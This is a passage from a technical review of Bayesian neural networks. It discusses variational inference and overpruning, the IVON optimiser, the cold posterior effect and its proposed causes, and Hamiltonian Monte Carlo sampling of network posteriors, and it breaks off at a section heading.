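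They also compared three families of Gaussians. The simplest adds noise of a fixed width to the weights, mean-field learns a separate width for each weight, and the richest also learns the correlations within each layer. The table gives the test log-likelihood on three datasets (higher is better).

| Family | Boston house prices | Concrete strength | Yacht resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | −2.54 | −3.07 | −0.70 |
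| Mean-field | −2.62 | −3.00 | −1.00 |
| Correlations within layers | −2.89 | −3.24 | −2.26 |

The richest family, which allows correlated weights, includes the other two, yet it gave the worst predictions on all three datasets. Trippe and Turner think fixed widths did better than mean-field because mean-field overprunes, whereas a network cannot prune a unit whose output weight has to stay noisy. The result for correlated weights is harder to interpret, because that method could not use a technique that reduced gradient noise in the other two.

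Trippe and Turner consider pruning a shortcoming of variational inference because the network uses so little of its capacity. Pruning can still look like a benefit, as in a digit classifier they cite by Blundell and colleagues, which could lose up to 98% of its weights while its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%.

### When the width goes to infinity

*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* proves an extreme version of this result. For a fixed dataset, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. The exact posterior's predictions instead converge to those of a Gaussian process that fits the data.

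The theorem assumes a fully connected network with independent standard normal priors, where each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of units feeding into it. The task is regression with Gaussian noise of constant variance. The activation function must have a bounded slope and be odd, meaning $\phi(-a) = -\phi(a)$, as with tanh. An output bias can still learn the average of the data.

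The proof is easiest to follow with one hidden layer of $M$ units. The average prediction is a sum over the units, and each contributes the mean of its output weight times its mean activation. Under the prior, the mean activation of an odd function is zero, so the means of both layers' weights must move away from zero to change the average prediction. Moving them adds to the divergence. For an input $x$ with $d$ entries, this gives

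$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]\big| \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{M}}\left(1 + \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The divergence of the best $q$ cannot grow indefinitely with the width, because this $q$ must score at least as well as the prior, and better predictions can raise the log-likelihood of a fixed dataset by only a limited amount. The bound therefore shrinks to zero as $M$ grows.

The theorem does not apply to ReLU units because their mean activation is positive under the prior. In a layer of $M$ units, moving the mean of every output weight by $1/\sqrt{M}$ changes the average prediction by an amount that does not vanish as $M$ grows, but adds only half a nat to the KL divergence at any width. The paper constructs a dataset on which very wide ReLU networks still learn from the data. In its experiments, wider ReLU networks fitted the data less well, but it was unclear whether they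 were returning to the prior.

The guarantee is too loose to apply to networks of ordinary size, because it requires the width to be large compared with the number of examples raised to the power $L+1$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. For 50,000 examples and one hidden layer, that is 2.5 billion units, ignoring constants. In practice, convergence can happen at much smaller widths. With two training points labelled −1 and 1, networks with more than about 1,000 units gave average predictions within roughly 0.01 of the prior's.

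### Noisy gradients and missing correlations

Random weights also make it harder to optimise the objective. Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019), in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, trace this problem to the geometry of Gaussians with many dimensions. If $D$ weights each have standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of $D$ terms that average $\sigma^2$. The distance is therefore about

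$$\sigma\sqrt{D}$$

With a million weights and $\sigma = 0.1$ for each weight, nearly every sample is between 99.8 and 100.2 from the centre of the distribution. The density is highest at the centre, but there is far more space further out. Two samples are about 141 apart, so the gradients computed from them can differ greatly.

In a convolutional layer with 512 channels, the variance of the gradients at the start of training exploded once $\sigma$ exceeded about 0.3. With a standard normal prior, the KL term is lowest at $\sigma = 1$, so it pushes $\sigma$ into the range where the gradients are least useful.

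Farquhar and colleagues tested the practical effect on retina scans. They used a network with about 1.3 million weights and tried 86 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size. With mean-field variational inference, 82% of the combinations did barely better than guessing and only 11% gave good results. On full-size scans with a network of 15 million weights, the method reached an AUC of 63.6%, compared with 93.0% for MC dropout.

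The researchers used several workarounds to raise mean-field's AUC to 93.9%. They first trained only the means with the ordinary loss, then switched to the variational objective with very small standard deviations, and stopped training before the standard deviations grew too large. They point out that the result is close to an ordinary network and no longer counts as an approximate posterior found by optimising the objective.

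Their own remedy is to sample the weights by picking a random direction and then drawing the distance from a one-dimensional Gaussian, so the distance no longer grows with $D$. This method reached an AUC of 94.3%, and 44% of the random settings gave good results. However, for the same $\sigma$, the samples lie much closer to the centre than those of an ordinary Gaussian, so some of the improvement may come from using less noise.

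The effects of noisy gradients are hard to distinguish from overpruning. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' runs, training accuracy began to fall after about 150 epochs, just as the gradient noise increased, and they attribute the fall to the noise. But the overall objective was still improving, as Trippe and Turner also saw, and this is what one would expect if the objective itself favours a poor fit.

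Modelling correlations between weights adds a storage problem. A full covariance matrix for a million weights has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up four terabytes at four bytes per entry, or about half that if the program uses the matrix's symmetry. Methods that need less memory restrict the correlations they can represent. Farquhar and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers had demonstrated richer variational distributions only on problems about the size of handwritten digit recognition or smaller.

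### What it took to train a variational ResNet in 2019

The variational scores on CIFAR-10 in the 2019 benchmark came from a heavily modified ResNet, an image network made of blocks that add the output of a few layers to their input. Ovadia and colleagues gave only one layer per block random weights, tuned the starting values and removed batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's values using their mean and variance over the current batch. They used SELU activations, which help to keep values at a stable scale without batch normalisation. They also estimated the width of the prior from the training data and used Flipout, which makes the gradients less noisy by giving the examples in a batch nearly independent weight noise. Most of these changes address the obstacles described above. Having fewer random weights reduces the divergence and the noise, and fitting the prior to the data reduces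 the penalty for moving away from the prior.

These modifications also complicate the comparison with the other methods. The variational network differed from the plain one in its normalisation and activation function, so its better scores under heavy corruption may not come entirely from Bayesian averaging.

### IVON, an optimiser for large variational networks

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) is the strongest reply to the claim that variational networks are hard to train. Its optimiser, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), trains a mean-field Gaussian with close to the same amount of computation as Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks. Adam uses a running average of squared gradients to set each weight's step size. IVON instead keeps a running estimate $h$ of the loss's curvature, and uses it to set both the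 step size and the standard deviation of each weight.

Let $m$ be the means, $N$ the number of training examples and $\delta$ the strength of weight decay. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw weights $\theta$ from Gaussians with means $m$ and standard deviations $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{N(h+\delta)}$.
2. Compute the gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss at $\theta$ on a batch of data.
3. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$.
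4. Update the running averages $g$ and $h$, with a small correction that keeps $h$ from becoming negative.
5. Move the means by $-\alpha\,(g + \delta m)/(h + \delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

The third step works because the gradient changes faster where the curvature is high. If the loss along one weight is $\tfrac{c}{2}(\theta - m)^2$, the gradient is $c(\theta - m)$, so $\hat h = c(\theta - m)^2/\sigma^2$. The expected value of $\hat h$ over draws of $\theta$ is exactly $c$, the curvature. An earlier optimiser, VOGN, needed the squared gradient of each example, which nearly doubled the training time.

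Training a small image network took nearly the same amount of computation with IVON as with Adam, but GPT-2 language models took about a fifth longer to train with IVON than with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay: 18.5 hours instead of 15.0 for 125 million weights, and 44.7 instead of 37.5 for 355 million. Shen and colleagues, who describe IVON's computational requirements as nearly identical to Adam's, suggest that the extra sampling and unoptimised code account for the difference. Averaging 64 samples at prediction time also takes about 64 times as much computation as using the mean weights alone.

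On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with about 26 million weights reached 77.5% accuracy with IVON, compared with 76.6% for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 75.2% for AdamW. The calibration errors were 0.022, 0.038 and 0.066, respectively. SGD is the fairer comparison because AdamW performed worse. Predicting with only IVON's mean weights gave 77.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.035, so most of the accuracy gain came from how IVON trains the means, while most of the calibration gain came from averaging predictions over sampled weights.

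When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 773 million weights, it reached a perplexity of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better. They tuned IVON's settings on a smaller model but took AdamW's from earlier work, which may have favoured IVON slightly. The model is small by 2026 standards, but according to the paper, no one had previously trained a language model of this size from scratch with variational learning.

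The divergence is also a smaller obstacle for language models. Training covered about 49 billion tokens, counting repeats. Even if only a tenth were distinct, there would be about six per weight. A trained model's log-likelihood is several nats per token better than guessing. If every token counts as an observation, this improvement in fit can outweigh the increase in divergence from narrowing the weight distributions.

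### How much depends on the starting width

IVON's results still depend on the starting value of $h$, which sets the Gaussians' initial width. Shen and colleagues varied this value for a ResNet-20 with 272,000 weights on CIFAR-10. The standard deviations in the table follow from the formula in the first step. The prior's standard deviation is 0.316.

| Starting value of $h$ | Starting standard deviation | Accuracy | ECE |
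|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.3% | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.033 |

The network with the widest initial Gaussians gave every class a probability of about 10%. It has the lowest calibration error in the table, which again shows why ECE should be reported with accuracy. A wide range of narrow initial widths works well, so the setting does not need very precise tuning, but the Gaussians have to start far narrower than the prior, as in the older workarounds.

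They probably also stay much narrower than the objective's optimum. For a weight that has no effect on the loss, the best standard deviation is that of the prior, 0.316. In these experiments, IVON took 200,000 steps, and each moved $h$ only a hundred-thousandth of the way to the new estimate. The weight's $h$ would therefore fall from 0.5 to about 0.07, and its standard deviation would rise from 0.006 to only 0.017.

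Even this unused weight has a divergence of about 2.4 nats, and weights with positive curvature end up even narrower. If most weights are of these two kinds, the total divergence is at least about 650,000 nats, more than five times what fitting all the labels could gain over guessing. The trained network would then score worse on its own objective than a network that guesses. This suggests that IVON succeeds on CIFAR-10 partly because training stops long before it reaches the optimum.

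Some evidence suggests that IVON's predictions still resemble those of the posterior. An earlier version won a 2021 competition that ranked methods by how closely their predictions matched those of HMC. The winning entry combined several runs and agreed with HMC on 78.7% of CIFAR-10 predictions, compared with 77.8% for the runner-up. Much of that agreement may come from combining separate runs, since the runner-up did this too.

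### IVON on shifted and unfamiliar data

The next table compares methods for training a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the AUROC for detecting house numbers and flowers as OOD images. SWAG fits a Gaussian to weights collected during training.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | House numbers | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.867 | 0.863 |
| Standard mean-field training | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
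| MC dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 0.230 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.6% | 0.198 | not reported | not reported |

Standard mean-field training and IVON fit the same family of Gaussians and began with the same widths, so the differences between them come from the optimiser and its settings. IVON was clearly better on in-distribution images. In OOD detection, its advantage over standard mean-field training was only one or two percentage points, and SWAG did about equally well. Five IVON runs combined had a better log-likelihood than the deep ensemble (0.179), but their calibration error was higher (0.029 against 0.014).

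Shen and colleagues also tested these networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. IVON performed best under mild corruption. Under severe corruption, SWAG was notably better, and IVON was roughly as good as the other Bayesian methods.

IVON also did moderately well in later work. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) applied it to LoRA, which adapts a language model by training small matrices added to its existing weights. After training on one set of science questions, IVON was 1.7% to 1.8% more accurate than AdamW on two related sets. On college-level questions, a larger shift, IVON was about as well calibrated as two other Bayesian methods, while AdamW was significantly overconfident.

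*Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) tested OOD detection by training networks on CIFAR-100 and checking whether they could recognise TinyImageNet images as unfamiliar. Averaging predictions over sampled weights raised IVON's AUROC slightly, from 0.718 with the mean weights alone to 0.739, but a rival optimiser that represents uncertainty without ordinary probabilities also reached 0.739.

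Researchers who adopt IVON differ on how easy it is to use. *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) describes it as a promising basis for training on private data because it requires no change to the architecture. However, Shen and colleagues found that IVON does not work well with batch normalisation and used another kind of normalisation on ImageNet. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) puts the computational overhead at only about 1%, but warns that some settings "require careful configuration".

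Engineering therefore no longer prevents variational networks from being trained at scale, but their objective still causes difficulty. When a network has few labels per weight, good results seem to require starting with narrow weight distributions and stopping training before the objective reaches its optimum. IVON users in that situation can expect better calibration for a modest increase in training time, but they have less reason to treat the spread of its predictions as the uncertainty of the true posterior.

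## Weight priors and the cold posterior effect

Optimisers such as IVON can bring an approximation closer to the posterior, but this only helps if the posterior itself predicts well. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled from the posteriors of two networks and got worse predictions than ordinary training gives. The predictions improved when they sampled from a narrower distribution than the one Bayes' rule gives. This is the cold posterior effect, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

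### What cooling does to a posterior

Tempering raises the posterior density to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature:

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big(p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and below 1 it is a cold posterior. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{(w-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right]^{1/T} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(w-\mu)^2}{2T\sigma^2}\right)$$

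so the standard deviation becomes $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. At a temperature of 0.01 it falls to a tenth, and as $T$ approaches zero only the MAP solution remains.

Cooling the posterior to $T = 0.01$ is equivalent to training on a hundred copies of every example and narrowing a Gaussian prior to a tenth of its width. The copies contain no new evidence, so a cold posterior understates uncertainty by design. If the prior and the likelihood were right, $T = 1$ would give the best predictions on average. So if cooling improves predictions, something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

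The practice was already common before it was named. Variational methods often multiply the divergence from the prior by a factor below 1, which tempers the likelihood without changing the prior. Wenzel and colleagues found published factors from 1/2 down to 0.00001. They also list four papers that sampled from cold posteriors, two of which originally did so because of coding mistakes. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at $T = 1$.

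### The 2020 experiment

Wenzel and colleagues used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Every weight had a standard Gaussian prior. They sampled the weights with stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo, which amounts to SGD with random noise added at each step. The strength of the noise sets the temperature. Unlike HMC, this method estimates gradients from small batches and never rejects a step, so it needs much less computation but is not exact. Each run on images made 1,500 passes through the training set and produced 27 networks to average.

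At $T = 1$, an image classifier that averaged many networks was 88.2% accurate, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained with SGD. Its accuracy and log-likelihood were clearly better at temperatures below 0.1, and its Brier score and calibration error also improved. Even at 0.0001, it beat the SGD network. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Averaging may account for some of the advantage over SGD at very low temperatures, because the SGD result came from one network. But averaging should also have helped at $T = 1$, so it doesn't explain the poor result there.

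Sampler error is the most obvious explanation for the cold posterior effect, and Wenzel and colleagues tested for it in three ways. They estimated that averaging infinitely many networks at $T = 1$ would lower the negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 only from about 0.36 to 0.34, which is still worse than cooling. They also compared the random motion of the simulation with its theoretical distribution, and 98.9% of the measurements fell inside the 99% range. Finally, they generated data from a small network drawn from the prior, so that $T = 1$ had to be best on average. It was best with both HMC and the sampler that needs less computation.

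These checks make a gross error unlikely, but they do not prove that the sampler covered the whole posterior of a large network. The small networks had ten units per layer and 100 training points. On film reviews, the sampler's settings may have mattered a lot. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports 85.5% accuracy at $T = 1$ with the default settings of the same code, compared with about 82% for Wenzel and colleagues. But the cold posterior effect did reappear on CIFAR-10.

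### Networks drawn from the prior

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. To see what predictions the prior implies, they drew weights for the ResNet-20 from the standard Gaussian and ran the untrained networks on all the CIFAR-10 training images. Each network concentrated its predictions on the same few classes for nearly every image. These classes differed from network to network, so the average prediction over 100 networks was close to 10% for each class, which hid the concentration in the individual networks.

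This prior is absurd if taken literally, because someone who believed it and saw one picture labelled "ship" would expect most other pictures to be labelled "ship" too, whatever they showed.

Wenzel and colleagues divided the variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer, as a standard method for initialising networks does, but the draws were still concentrated. They stayed concentrated when the biases were almost exactly zero. Cooling improved the trained classifier at every prior variance they tried except 0.001, which gave poor results at all temperatures.

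However, functions sampled from the prior are weak evidence about the posterior, because a training set of 50,000 images in ten equally common classes quickly rules out functions that give nearly every image the same label. The posterior depends on which functions the prior favours among those that fit the data, which this experiment doesn't measure. Wenzel and colleagues also found that larger fully connected networks had lower optimal temperatures. A poor prior could explain this, since each label has to constrain more weights in a larger network, but other explanations also predict a stronger effect when labels are scarce relative to weights.

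The cold posterior effect led Fortuin and colleagues to explore alternatives to Gaussian priors in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021). The evidence that better priors generally fix the effect is mixed. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that earlier work found that data-based priors seemed to weaken the effect in smaller models, but that the effect grew in larger ones.

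### Data augmentation

The CIFAR-10 experiment used data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the training images so that the network learns to ignore these changes. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* tests the role of augmentation with the sampler from 2020. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, for batch normalisation and filter response normalisation, which normalises each image separately.

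| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T = 1$ | Accuracy at $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling the posterior raised accuracy by about four percentage points with data augmentation and lowered it without augmentation. The log-likelihood followed the same pattern, and the type of normalisation made little difference to it. Based on these results, the paper calls the cold posterior effect largely an artifact of data augmentation.

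Augmentation can cause the effect because the software replaces each image's log-likelihood with an average over altered versions of that image. With four pixels of padding on each side, there are 81 ways to crop a CIFAR-10 image to its original size, or 162 with flips. If the network treated these versions as unrelated images, each would count as 1/162 of a label, and a temperature of about 0.006 would restore its full weight. Real networks give similar answers for shifted copies, so the true correction should be smaller, but there is no agreed formula for it. Wenzel and colleagues argue from an analysis of augmented likelihoods that the size of the dataset should not change, while *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* calls a lower temperature arguably reasonable.

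Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test themselves, with filter response normalisation and no augmentation. The best temperature, 0.019, gave 87.8% accuracy, compared with 87.1% at $T = 1$, and the log-likelihoods were nearly equal. They called the result slightly inconclusive. The accuracy gap is about three standard errors, but comparing the best of several temperatures with a fixed one favours cooling. At most a small part of the original four-point deficit remained.

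Few people would train an image classifier without augmentation, because SGD would lose accuracy too. But in the table, augmentation adds only half a point to the batch-normalised network at $T = 1$, compared with nearly six points at $T = 0.1$. To benefit from augmented images, a user therefore has to cool the posterior or find a likelihood that accounts for them properly.

### Labels that are cleaner than the model assumes

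Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2020 that how people curate datasets could explain the cold posterior effect. Suppose curators keep an image only if three annotators independently choose the same label. If each picks "cat" with probability 0.9, all three pick it with probability $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. The log-likelihood of the agreed label is three times that of a single label, so a model that counts it once gives the data too little weight. Tempering the likelihood with $T = 1/3$ would correct this.

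Curation also answers an objection that Wenzel and colleagues raised against treating a cold likelihood as an ordinary one. Class probabilities raised to a power above one add up to less than one, so the missing probability has to go to an extra outcome. They considered it non-Bayesian to invent an outcome that cannot occur. With curated data, the extra outcome does occur, because curators discard images on which the annotators disagree.

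The size of the effect is harder to explain this way. A likelihood temperature of 0.01 would correspond to a hundred annotators who all agree, and cooling helped at far lower temperatures in the 2020 experiment. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* notes that curation accounts for only part of the effect.

Kapoor and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the likelihood overstates the noise in the labels. A single image shows the idea. Let $\theta$ be the probability of its recorded label in a two-class problem, and suppose that every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After one label, the tempered posterior for $\theta$ has the mean

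$$\frac{1/T + 1}{1/T + 2}$$

At $T = 1$ this is 2/3, so the model still gives the other class a probability of 1/3, which is far too high if the annotators are right 99% of the time. At $T = 0.01$, the mean is 0.99. A network pools information across images, so its uncertainty need not be this large, but the effect has the same direction. When labels are clean, cooling can make up for a model that assumes noisy labels.

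Neither account can fully explain the effect, because CIFAR-10's labels are just as clean without augmentation, yet in the test above cooling made the predictions worse when augmentation was not used. Augmentation may make an existing mismatch large enough to matter, since it reduces the weight of each label for each version of an image.

### Several causes, one symptom

The cold posterior effect may have more than one cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that each of the three factors in its title can produce the effect on its own. If so, removing one factor from an experiment would eliminate the effect only if the others were absent or weak.

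*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), drawing on a paper by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, offers a condition that covers all these cases. It includes a proof that the cold posterior effect occurs only when the posterior underfits, meaning that the posterior could fit the training data better and still predict well. A wrong prior or likelihood therefore produces the effect only if it leads to underfitting. This condition fits the evidence on augmentation and clean labels, where the model gives each label too little weight, and it explains why larger networks with the same data benefit more from cooling. It also makes temperature a reasonable setting to tune, but it does not identify which cause is at work in a particular network.

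Later work suggests the effect is not limited to augmented images. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that the effect depends on the architecture and that augmentation does not explain it in every model. *Priors Matter* (2025) finds it in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. The study trained Bayesian agents on simplified Atari games at five temperatures, with 50 runs each, and colder posteriors performed better. This is surprising because these agents use their uncertainty to decide what to explore, and cooling reduces it.

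### What HMC showed about priors and temperature

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* also contains the most direct evidence against the bad-prior explanation, from HMC run without data augmentation. On film reviews, among temperatures from 0.03 to 10, HMC had its best accuracy and log-likelihood at $T = 1$, though colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. At $T = 1$, the Bayesian average beat both SGD and a deep ensemble on accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration. There was no matching HMC temperature experiment on CIFAR-10, so the claim about images depends on the sampler that needs less compute.

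The width of the prior mattered little over a wide range. The researchers tried variances from 1/40 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 1/160 to 1 on film reviews, with one short HMC chain for each. Very narrow priors hurt performance, but every width they tried gave better results than SGD. Changing the shape of the prior made even less difference on film reviews:

| Prior | Accuracy | ECE | Log-likelihood |
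|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | 0.029 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic | 86.9% | 0.024 | −0.304 |

The logistic prior, which allows more large weights than a Gaussian, did best on all three measures. With 80 samples from one chain for each prior, the differences are too small to support a ranking.

The study suggests why wide priors do no harm. Large weights produce class probabilities near 0 or 1, and widening the prior further hardly changes probabilities that extreme. Individual networks from the posterior may therefore be badly overconfident, but they make different mistakes. On some test images, the chain moved between networks almost certain of the right class and networks almost certain of a wrong one, and their average was well calibrated. The researchers conclude that the architecture does more than the weight prior to determine which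 functions a network tends to represent.

### Two priors that the data cannot tell apart

All these comparisons of priors used test data that resembled the training data. A prior that hardly matters there can matter a great deal elsewhere, as a model with two weights shows:

$$f(x) = a x + b\max(0,\, x - 2)$$

Both weights have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Suppose there are 1,000 observations at inputs of −1 and 1, with noise variance 1 and a least-squares slope of 2. The second term is zero at these inputs, so the data determine $a$ but provide no information about $b$. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the prediction, excluding noise.

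| Prior width $s$ | Prediction at $x = 1$ | Prediction at $x = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.998 ± 0.032 | 9.99 ± 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.000 ± 0.032 | 10.00 ± 30 |

The two priors are nearly indistinguishable at $x = 1$, where people would test them, but their uncertainty differs tenfold at $x = 5$. A validation set drawn from the same inputs as the training data couldn't show which prior is right.

Large networks appear to have many weights like $b$. In the HMC experiments, the posterior standard deviation of most weights was close to that of the prior, so the data had barely narrowed them, at least individually. D'Angelo and Henning accordingly stress that the choice of weight prior strongly affects OOD detection. This is compatible with the finding that prior width seemed unimportant for accuracy on familiar images, because the two findings concern different inputs.

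With $s = 1$, cooling the full posterior to $T = 0.01$ reduces the standard deviation at $x = 5$ from 3 to 0.3, even though no observation provides information about $b$. Tempering only the likelihood, as variational methods do, would leave the uncertainty in $b$ unchanged. The two kinds of tempering can therefore give similar predictions on familiar data but very different uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs.

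But lower temperatures can improve accuracy under shift. On handwritten digits with added noise, HMC at $T = 1$ lost accuracy much faster than SGD. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports that changing the width of the prior could not close the gap, but lowering the temperature to 0.001 did. A cold posterior concentrates on weights like those SGD finds, which coped better with this noise. Cooling may therefore improve accuracy on noisy images but remove some of the spread meant to expose inputs of an unknown class.

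### Letting the data choose the width

One response is to treat the width of the prior, $s$, as unknown and estimate it from the data. In the example, a slope of 2 is most probable if $s$ is also 2, which gives a standard deviation of 6 at $x = 5$. The data now affect the uncertainty about $b$, but only through the assumption that $a$ and $b$ come from the same distribution. If weights that matter only for unfamiliar inputs come from a different distribution, the estimate will be wrong and familiar data will not reveal the error.

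*Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) shows that the posterior of an infinitely wide network becomes a Student-t process if the variances of the last hidden layer and the noise follow an inverse-gamma distribution. This process gives more probability to extreme values than the Gaussian process that fixed variances produce.

Researchers disagree about whether to replace the standard Gaussian prior, and with what. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* studies priors that favour sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. It points out that networks have so many weights that it is hard to connect a distribution over them with the data. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) still advocates a Gaussian with the same width for all weights.

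### Priors set directly on functions

People rarely have beliefs about individual weights, but they often have beliefs about functions. An engineer may expect a temperature curve to be smooth and to vary by about ten degrees. A function-space prior starts from such a belief, usually expressed as a Gaussian process. One way to build it is to choose a set of inputs, draw untrained networks from the weight prior, and compare their outputs at those inputs with the values of functions drawn from the Gaussian process. An optimiser then adjusts the weight prior until the two sets of outputs have similar distributions. Bayesian inference then proceeds as usual with the adjusted prior.

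Adjusting only the weights may not be enough, because the activation function also limits which functions a network can produce. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) reports that a shallow, wide network can imitate a Gaussian process faithfully when both are learned together. An earlier method needed deep networks with complicated priors, which made the posterior harder to learn.

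*Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) trains a "prior network" to reproduce random functions from a chosen process, freezes it, and adds its output to that of a second network trained on the real data. A penalty on the second network's weights controls how far the sum can move from the prior functions. According to the paper, ensembles with ordinary weight priors are particularly sensitive to their settings, and several studies have found function-space priors more robust when a model chooses which experiments to run next.

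These methods impose the desired behaviour only at the inputs used for matching. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the methods currently work on a specified part of the input space and do not automatically extend to OOD data. If someone matched the two-weight model to a Gaussian process at inputs between −1 and 1, the width of the prior on $b$ would have no effect on the match and could take any value. Including $x = 5$ would determine the width, but a user would have to expect inputs that large to know to include it.

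When a model takes a single number as input, a user can spread the matching inputs over a wide range and be fairly safe. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and no practical set of matching inputs covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Someone who knows the likely shift can do better, and Izmailov and colleagues used such knowledge to design a weight prior against particular corruptions. A detector for unfamiliar images has to be built without that knowledge, so its uncertainty still depends largely on how the architecture extends the prior to inputs where nobody checked it.

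## Sampling the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* samples the posterior as accurately as the available hardware allowed, in an attempt to separate faults caused by approximating the posterior from faults in the posterior itself. It then compares the resulting predictions with those of methods that need less computation.

### One iteration, step by step

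HMC treats the weights $w$ as the position of a particle and gives the particle a momentum $m$, with one entry per weight. The particle's total energy is

$$H(w, m) = -\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) - \log p(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|m\|^2$$

The first two terms are the particle's height on the posterior landscape, and the last is its energy of motion. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw every entry of $m$ from a standard Gaussian.
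2. Simulate the particle's motion in many small steps of size $\Delta$. Each one adjusts the momentum using the slope of the log-density, moves the weights by $\Delta m$, and adjusts the momentum again.
3. Compare the energy at the end with the energy at the start. If it has not risen, keep the new weights. If it has risen by $\delta$, keep them with probability $e^{-\delta}$, and otherwise record the old weights again.

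Exact motion would conserve energy, so any change in energy comes from numerical error. A proposal that raises the energy by 0.3 has a 74% chance of acceptance, while one that raises it by 3 has a 5% chance. Because of this acceptance test, numerical errors slow the chain down but do not change the distribution it converges to.

The researchers chose the length of each path from a case with an exact solution. If a weight's distribution were a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$, the particle would swing back and forth like a weight on a spring:

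$$w(t) = w_0\cos(t/\alpha) + \alpha\, m_0 \sin(t/\alpha)$$

At $t = \pi\alpha/2$, a quarter of a period, the first term is zero and $w = \alpha m_0$. The new weight no longer depends on the old one, so it is an independent draw from the Gaussian. A network's posterior is not this simple, but most weights had a posterior standard deviation close to the prior's, so the researchers used the same trajectory length. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, one sample takes 70,248 steps.

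### 60 million passes through the data

Each of those steps requires the gradient over the whole training set, because the acceptance test is valid only for the exact log-density. The researchers spread the work over 512 TPUv3 devices, Google's processors for machine learning. They used a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For the IMDB film reviews, they used a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers.

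They made several changes so that the posterior would be well defined and easier to sample. They left out data augmentation, which would have made the log-density random. They replaced batch normalisation because it makes the prediction for one image depend on others in the batch. Using a smooth activation function instead of ReLU raised the acceptance rate. They also trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR images so that the data would divide evenly among the devices.

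The CIFAR-10 experiment used three chains from different random starts, discarding the first 50 iterations of each and keeping the next 240. Each iteration took about an hour. Together, the chains needed over 60 million passes through the training data, about 2,400 times as many as the deep ensemble of 50 networks in the same study. Larger steps would have reduced the computation, but steps 50 times as large lowered the average acceptance rate from 72% to 12.5% and gave a much worse log-likelihood.

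### Better on familiar images, worse on corrupted ones

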